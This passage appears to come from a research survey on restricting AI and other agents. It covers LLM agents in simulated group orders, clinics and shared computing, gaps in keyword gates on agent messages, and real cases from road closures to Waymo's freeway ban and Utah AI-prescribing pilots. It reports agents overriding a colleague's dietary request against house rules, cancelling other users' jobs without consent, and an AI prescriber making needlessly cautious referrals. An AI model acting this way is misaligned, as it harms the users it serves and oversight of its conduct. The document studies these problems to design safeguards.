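The measure of success differs by task. For code merging, it is the value of the merged work as a share of the best feasible plan's value. For the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked. For group orders, it is how often the final order respected one user's special request. The last two rows come from repeating orders that had failed before, so their percentages can't be compared with those for the house rules.

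The two restrictions on group orders show that it matters which action the supervisor forbids, and when. In one scenario, an office worker with celiac disease asks for two plain side dishes so that colleagues can have proper meals within the budget. Across the scenarios, the special request had been sent to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of completed orders, but that agent had seen it in only 47–67% of them, because an agent could check out before a waiting message reached it. Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages fixes this directly. Letting only a lead check out does not, because the lead can also check out too early.

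In the clinic, by contrast, agents offered urgent patients a waiting list or a later date when they should have booked a same-day visit. A supervisor could forbid these alternatives, but the agent might then do nothing, like the parked cart. Passive agents in large teams present the same difficulty. Instructions can specify what agents should do, but agents do not always follow them. Although the house rules prohibited agents from changing another person's items without a message from that person's agent, at least one agent still overrode the special request in 73% of Opus 5 runs and 58% of Sonnet 5 runs.

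### Why the set of permitted actions is hard to define

Earlier sections assumed that a supervisor could decide in advance which actions to forbid in each state. Language-model agents act mostly by writing text, and there are far too many possible texts to list. A model that chooses from 50,000 word fragments can write about 10⁹⁴ different messages of 20 fragments. A command line causes the same problem, since permission to use it covers every command the computer will accept.

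A rule about text has to describe a category of messages, and a simple description can block harmless messages and miss harmful ones. The gate used by Shi and colleagues rejects any message with the word "password", including "never send me your password", but allows a promise to reveal confidential details later if the message avoids the listed words. To find such gaps, they gave the seller a deliberately weak prompt, had another language model label violations, and used the failures to propose new rules. They tested candidates from 26 families and kept three, all about privacy.

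With only the fixed rules, the judging model found violations in 57.0% of new negotiations with hostile buyers. The three added rules lowered this to 31.1% and blocked nothing in negotiations with ordinary buyers. Adding a rule from each of the 26 families lowered it to 28.9%, but wrongly blocked actions in 13.3% of ordinary negotiations. These violation rates depend on the judging model's labels, and neither set of rules comes close to the guarantee a shield gives in a warehouse.

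Even a precisely defined tool can be used for different purposes. In the computing task of Paliskara and colleagues, agents could cancel any job, including those of other users. Agents built on some models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The designer could allow agents to cancel only their own jobs. But runs in which agents interfered with others' jobs usually achieved a higher total value than other runs of the same scenario, so a ban that protects individual users might make the group worse off.

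Actions that are harmless alone can also cause harm together. A limit of $500 per order does not stop an agent from placing ten orders of $499. If one agent may read customer records and another may send email, neither can leak the records alone, but they can together if they exchange messages. Separate tool lists permit every combination of the listed actions, just as separate action masks do. A gate can catch some of these cases if it keeps a record of earlier actions. In a simulated shop, Shi and colleagues added a rule against ordering a product while an earlier order from the same supplier was still in transit. Duplicate orders fell from 12 of 12 risky cases to none, and all 12 normal orders went through.

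That rule was easy to write because an order has a product, a supplier and a delivery status. No comparable rule covers the sepsis program, because the harm came from how the finished program classified patients rather than from any particular edit. Designers can make more actions checkable by replacing general tools with narrow ones, such as replacing a command line with a function that accepts only a product and a quantity. The agent can then do only the jobs that somebody planned for, but people often choose a language model because they cannot plan for every job.

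## What restrictions have done in deployed systems

Researchers can run a simulation with and without a restriction and compare the results. A city that closes a road usually can't observe what would have happened if the road had stayed open, and other things change at the same time. Real cases are therefore weak evidence about cause and effect, but they show responses that no experimenter thought to include.

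### Road closures

Road closures in Seoul, New York and Stuttgart are often cited as real examples of Braess's paradox, but the evidence for them is weaker than their fame suggests. *TraSculptor* (2025), which presents a planning tool for road networks, mentions all three and refers readers to an online encyclopedia for more.

Seoul is the best-documented case. In 2003 the city began to demolish an elevated expressway through its centre and restore the stream underneath. The expressway and a connected road carried 168,000 vehicles each weekday, according to *Seoul*, a draft case study by Flores Dewey (2016). Plus magazine reports that traffic then sped up around the city, but the city's own account, Seoul Solution's *Removal of Overpasses in Seoul to Improve the Cityscape & Transportation Environment*, says only that congestion was "not as severe as had been expected".

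Even if traffic did speed up, the closure was not the only possible cause. Flores Dewey describes how the city also reorganised its bus network at about the same time, partly to make up for the lost road. It added priority lanes, replaced old buses and combined bus and subway fares. Bus ridership rose 15.1% and subway ridership 3.3% between 2003 and the end of 2008, according to the Landscape Performance Series. In an interview reprinted in Streetsblog NYC's *Seoul’s New Heart* (2006), a Seoul planner named Hwang credits Braess's paradox with inspiring the project but also recalls that "a lot of people just gave up their cars".

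In Braess's paradox, the same drivers make the same trips and arrive sooner because they take other routes. Veitch Lister's *Braess's paradox and generated traffic*, a post by a transport consultancy, stresses that real changes in road capacity also alter how many trips people make, and when. If thousands of people in Seoul switched to the bus, the remaining drivers could have gained time because there were fewer cars on the road, which is a different mechanism from Braess's paradox.

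Tittel recounts in *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* that New York's transportation commissioner closed the busy 42nd Street for one day in April 1990, for Earth Day. People expected gridlock, but Plus magazine, citing a newspaper report from that December, writes that traffic flow improved. Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year, so the traffic should not be compared with an ordinary weekday's, and drivers who had heard the warnings may have stayed away. Veitch Lister also notes that in Braess's original example, the paradox appears only at intermediate levels of congestion.

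Stuttgart built new roads in the late 1960s, and traffic reportedly improved only after the city closed a section of them. *The Braess Paradox*, from the Virtual Center for Supernetworks, reports instead that the city tore the road up. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) credits a 1970 paper by Murchland with an early real example "consistent with" the paradox. Without counts from the surrounding streets, it is hard to claim much more than that. Traffic may have improved simply because drivers had time to get used to the new layout.

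The well-known examples are also a selected group, because closures that only cause traffic jams don't become famous. Lifting a restriction can help too. The South Korean city of Uijeongbu suspended a bus-only lane after doubts about its usefulness, and The Asia Business Daily's *Uijeongbu City Sees Traffic Congestion Ease on Sinpyeonghwa-ro* reports that a rush-hour trip along the route became about 4 minutes, or 21.5%, shorter. That figure comes from the city's own before-and-after analysis, so it has some of the same weaknesses.

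The road cases suggest that closing a major road can do much less damage than planners fear, but none of them shows that the same drivers, making the same trips, arrived sooner because a road was closed.

### Trading halts and price limits

Stock exchanges restrict far more decision-makers at once, and more strictly. A *trading halt* temporarily stops all trading, and a *price limit* forbids trades outside a certain price range. The exchange's computers enforce both, so neither human brokers nor trading programs can get around them on that exchange.

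China introduced a market-wide halt, or *circuit breaker*, in January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, it stopped for the rest of the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon. Trading resumed after the pause, and within minutes the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the index hit both thresholds again, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

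The likely problem was the narrow gap between the two thresholds. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two points would end trading until the next day. Anyone who might need to sell had a reason to do so immediately, even at a price that seemed too low, and every sale brought the limit closer. Economists call this rush the *magnet effect*. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models it, and *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result, in which a halt makes prices more likely to reach the threshold.

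But investors had other reasons to sell that week. Manufacturing data were weak, the currency was falling, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index ended January about 21% below its end-2015 level, although the circuit breaker was not in force for most of the month. The rule probably increased the losses on two days, but it did not cause the slump.

Studies disagree about whether price limits on individual shares make prices move faster towards the limit. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) examined short-interval price data from Taiwan, where a share could not trade beyond a daily limit. It found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit set off a short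 auction, after which trading continued. The auctions could explain the different results, since traders have less reason to rush if they will soon be able to trade again. The effect is hard to isolate in any such study because a price usually gets close to its limit after important news, which can keep pushing it in the same direction whether or not there is a limit.

The thresholds in the United States are further apart. Trading stops for 15 minutes when the market falls 7%, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the market hit the first threshold on four days but never reached the second. This suggests that a halt does not always drive the market to the next threshold, although we cannot know what would have happened on those days without the halts.

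Halting trading in one security can also disrupt agents that need prices for several. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, according to a research note by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Many of those products are baskets of shares, and some firms run programs that keep a basket's price in line with its contents. These programs need current prices for both, and the halts made some of those prices unavailable. Each halt followed a rule that was sensible for a single security, but together the halts interfered with trading that normally stabilises the market.

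For a supervisor of learning agents, the lesson applies to limits that depend on the agents' combined behavior. A shield still guarantees safety when agents rush toward such a limit, but nothing guarantees that a restriction meant to improve welfare will still improve it. The designer of such a restriction has to consider how agents will behave as they approach the limit, as well as after it applies.

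### Supervisors for waterway locks

Industrial engineers have used the supervisory control theory of the 1980s to compute restrictions for real machinery. *Supervisory Control Synthesis for a Waterway Lock* (Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a lock in Tilburg, in the Netherlands. A lock moves ships between two water levels. An operator gives commands to its gates, valves and traffic lights, which are separate components. The supervisor blocks any command that would break a rule. For instance, the gates at one end must not open while those at the other end are open, or while the water levels on either side of them differ.

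Programmers traditionally write these interlocks by hand and then test them. With synthesis, engineers describe each component and each rule separately, and a computer works out when to block each command. If a rule changes, they edit it and rerun the computation. The computation also exposes rules that together would keep the lock from completing its cycle.

People still have three jobs, two of which are the same for any shield. They must check that the model fits the actual lock, including the ways a sensor or valve can fail. They must also check that the rules mean what the operators intend, usually by running the supervisor in a simulation.

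The third job is translating the supervisor into a program for an industrial controller. *PLC-Based Implementation of Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems* (Fabian and Hellgren, 1998) explains why this is difficult. The theory assumes that events happen one at a time, but the controller repeatedly reads all its sensors and then computes its outputs. If two signals change between readings, it cannot tell which changed first. A least restrictive supervisor may also permit several commands at once, so the program needs a rule for choosing among them.

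The gain so far is mainly in engineering. A study of this kind tests whether the finished controller follows its rules. It does not compare accidents at locks that use synthesised supervisors with accidents at locks that use handwritten interlocks. Any difference would probably be hard to detect, because good handwritten interlocks already prevent the obvious disasters. The components of a lock also have no interests, so they will not try to get around the rules.

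### Freeways closed to driverless cars

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, whose driverless taxis are learned systems, from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any of the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the company may still carry passengers on surface streets, where it provides over half a million trips a week across its markets.

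Two incidents led to the order. On 5 November, three of the cars drove into an active construction closure, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In the other incident, described in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo says the construction-zone incident involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV was concerned that such incursions kept happening. Similar ones in May had led Waymo to pause freeway rides. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo then issued a voluntary recall and updated the software. The cars returned to freeways around the end of July.

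The failed fix, a rule against entering construction zones, works only if the car can detect that it is approaching one, which it had failed to do. The DMV's ban on freeways needs little more than a map, so it does not depend on that faulty ability, but it also rules out a great deal of harmless driving. Designers of shields make the same trade when they forbid a whole region because their sensors cannot locate the hazard inside it.

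The ban's effect on overall safety is still unknown. It prevents incursions into freeway construction zones as long as Waymo obeys it, but it also moves trips onto surface streets, which have more pedestrians, cyclists and junctions. Measuring the effect would require comparing injuries per completed trip on both kinds of route. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's order covers only California. Waymo's other markets would therefore be the most obvious control group, but Waymo has decided to leave freeways there too.

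### An AI prescriber with a short list

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system may offer only treatments applied to the skin, and severe acne is excluded. The system can only choose among preapproved treatment plans, so this restriction is an action mask in the strict sense. The company's twelve-month contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), limits the exemption to services in the company's approved proposal.

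Supervision loosens in stages.

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real-world cases. If they disagreed with 4% in the second stage, about 20 of the 500 patients would receive a prescription that a physician would have questioned. The short list is probably the pilot's most important safeguard. It limits the harm from such errors even if the 96% figure is too high, because the wrong acne cream is rarely dangerous.

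Another Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, sets numerical conditions for loosening review. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the system's first 250 decisions, which allows at most four disagreements, and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The longer second test matters because a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the first about one time in eight, if cases are independent.

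Doctronic has published some results from an older pilot, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions for 191 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. The system referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. By that count, about 9% of all cases were referred needlessly, and about 6% were recommended for renewals that a first reviewer questioned. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The company has responded that it can adjust the system to approve more renewals, which would reduce needless referrals but increase questionable renewals.

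The Waymo order and each Utah pilot apply to a single company's system, so they don't test a restriction on competing learners. Waymo's cars are copies of one system, and the company can change them all with an update. No rival gains when an agent obeys the limit, so these cases provide no evidence about the equilibrium effects that make welfare restrictions hard to design.

### Adapting to a limit, paying for it and lifting it

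Proofs and simulations cover only the actions included in their models, but people and companies can respond in other ways. The simulated drivers in Oesterle's comparison of closures and tolls could respond only by taking another route, while drivers in Seoul could also sell their cars. Traders responded by selling earlier. A supervisor that relies on a simulation should therefore be most wary of responses that the simulated agents could not make.

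A limit often burdens people other than the agent it restricts. Waymo's passengers may face longer trips, and Doctronic's patients wait for a physician when the system is too cautious. A shareholder who needed cash on 7 January 2016 could not sell on the exchange at any price, even if the limit benefited the market as a whole.

Authorities also need a way to relax a limit, which the formal theory mostly leaves out because a correct shield never has to be removed. China dropped its rule all at once. Utah loosens physicians' review in steps while keeping the list of treatments fixed. Waymo must convince the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the order stops it from collecting driverless experience on the California freeways where they failed. It will have to rely on simulations, test tracks or other supervised driving. As with a shielded learner that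 has never experienced a violation, this leaves open whether the cars will behave safely once the limit is lifted.

Few of these cases include a reward-based alternative. Seoul did not try a congestion charge on the expressway before demolishing it, and China did not test a tax on panic selling. California could in principle have fined Waymo for each incursion, but it would have had to accept more incursions to find out whether the fines worked. In Utah, the agreement forbids Nolla Health from disclaiming liability for harm from its system's outputs, so the company faces a financial penalty as well as a restriction. If the pilot goes well, its results will not show how much each contributed.
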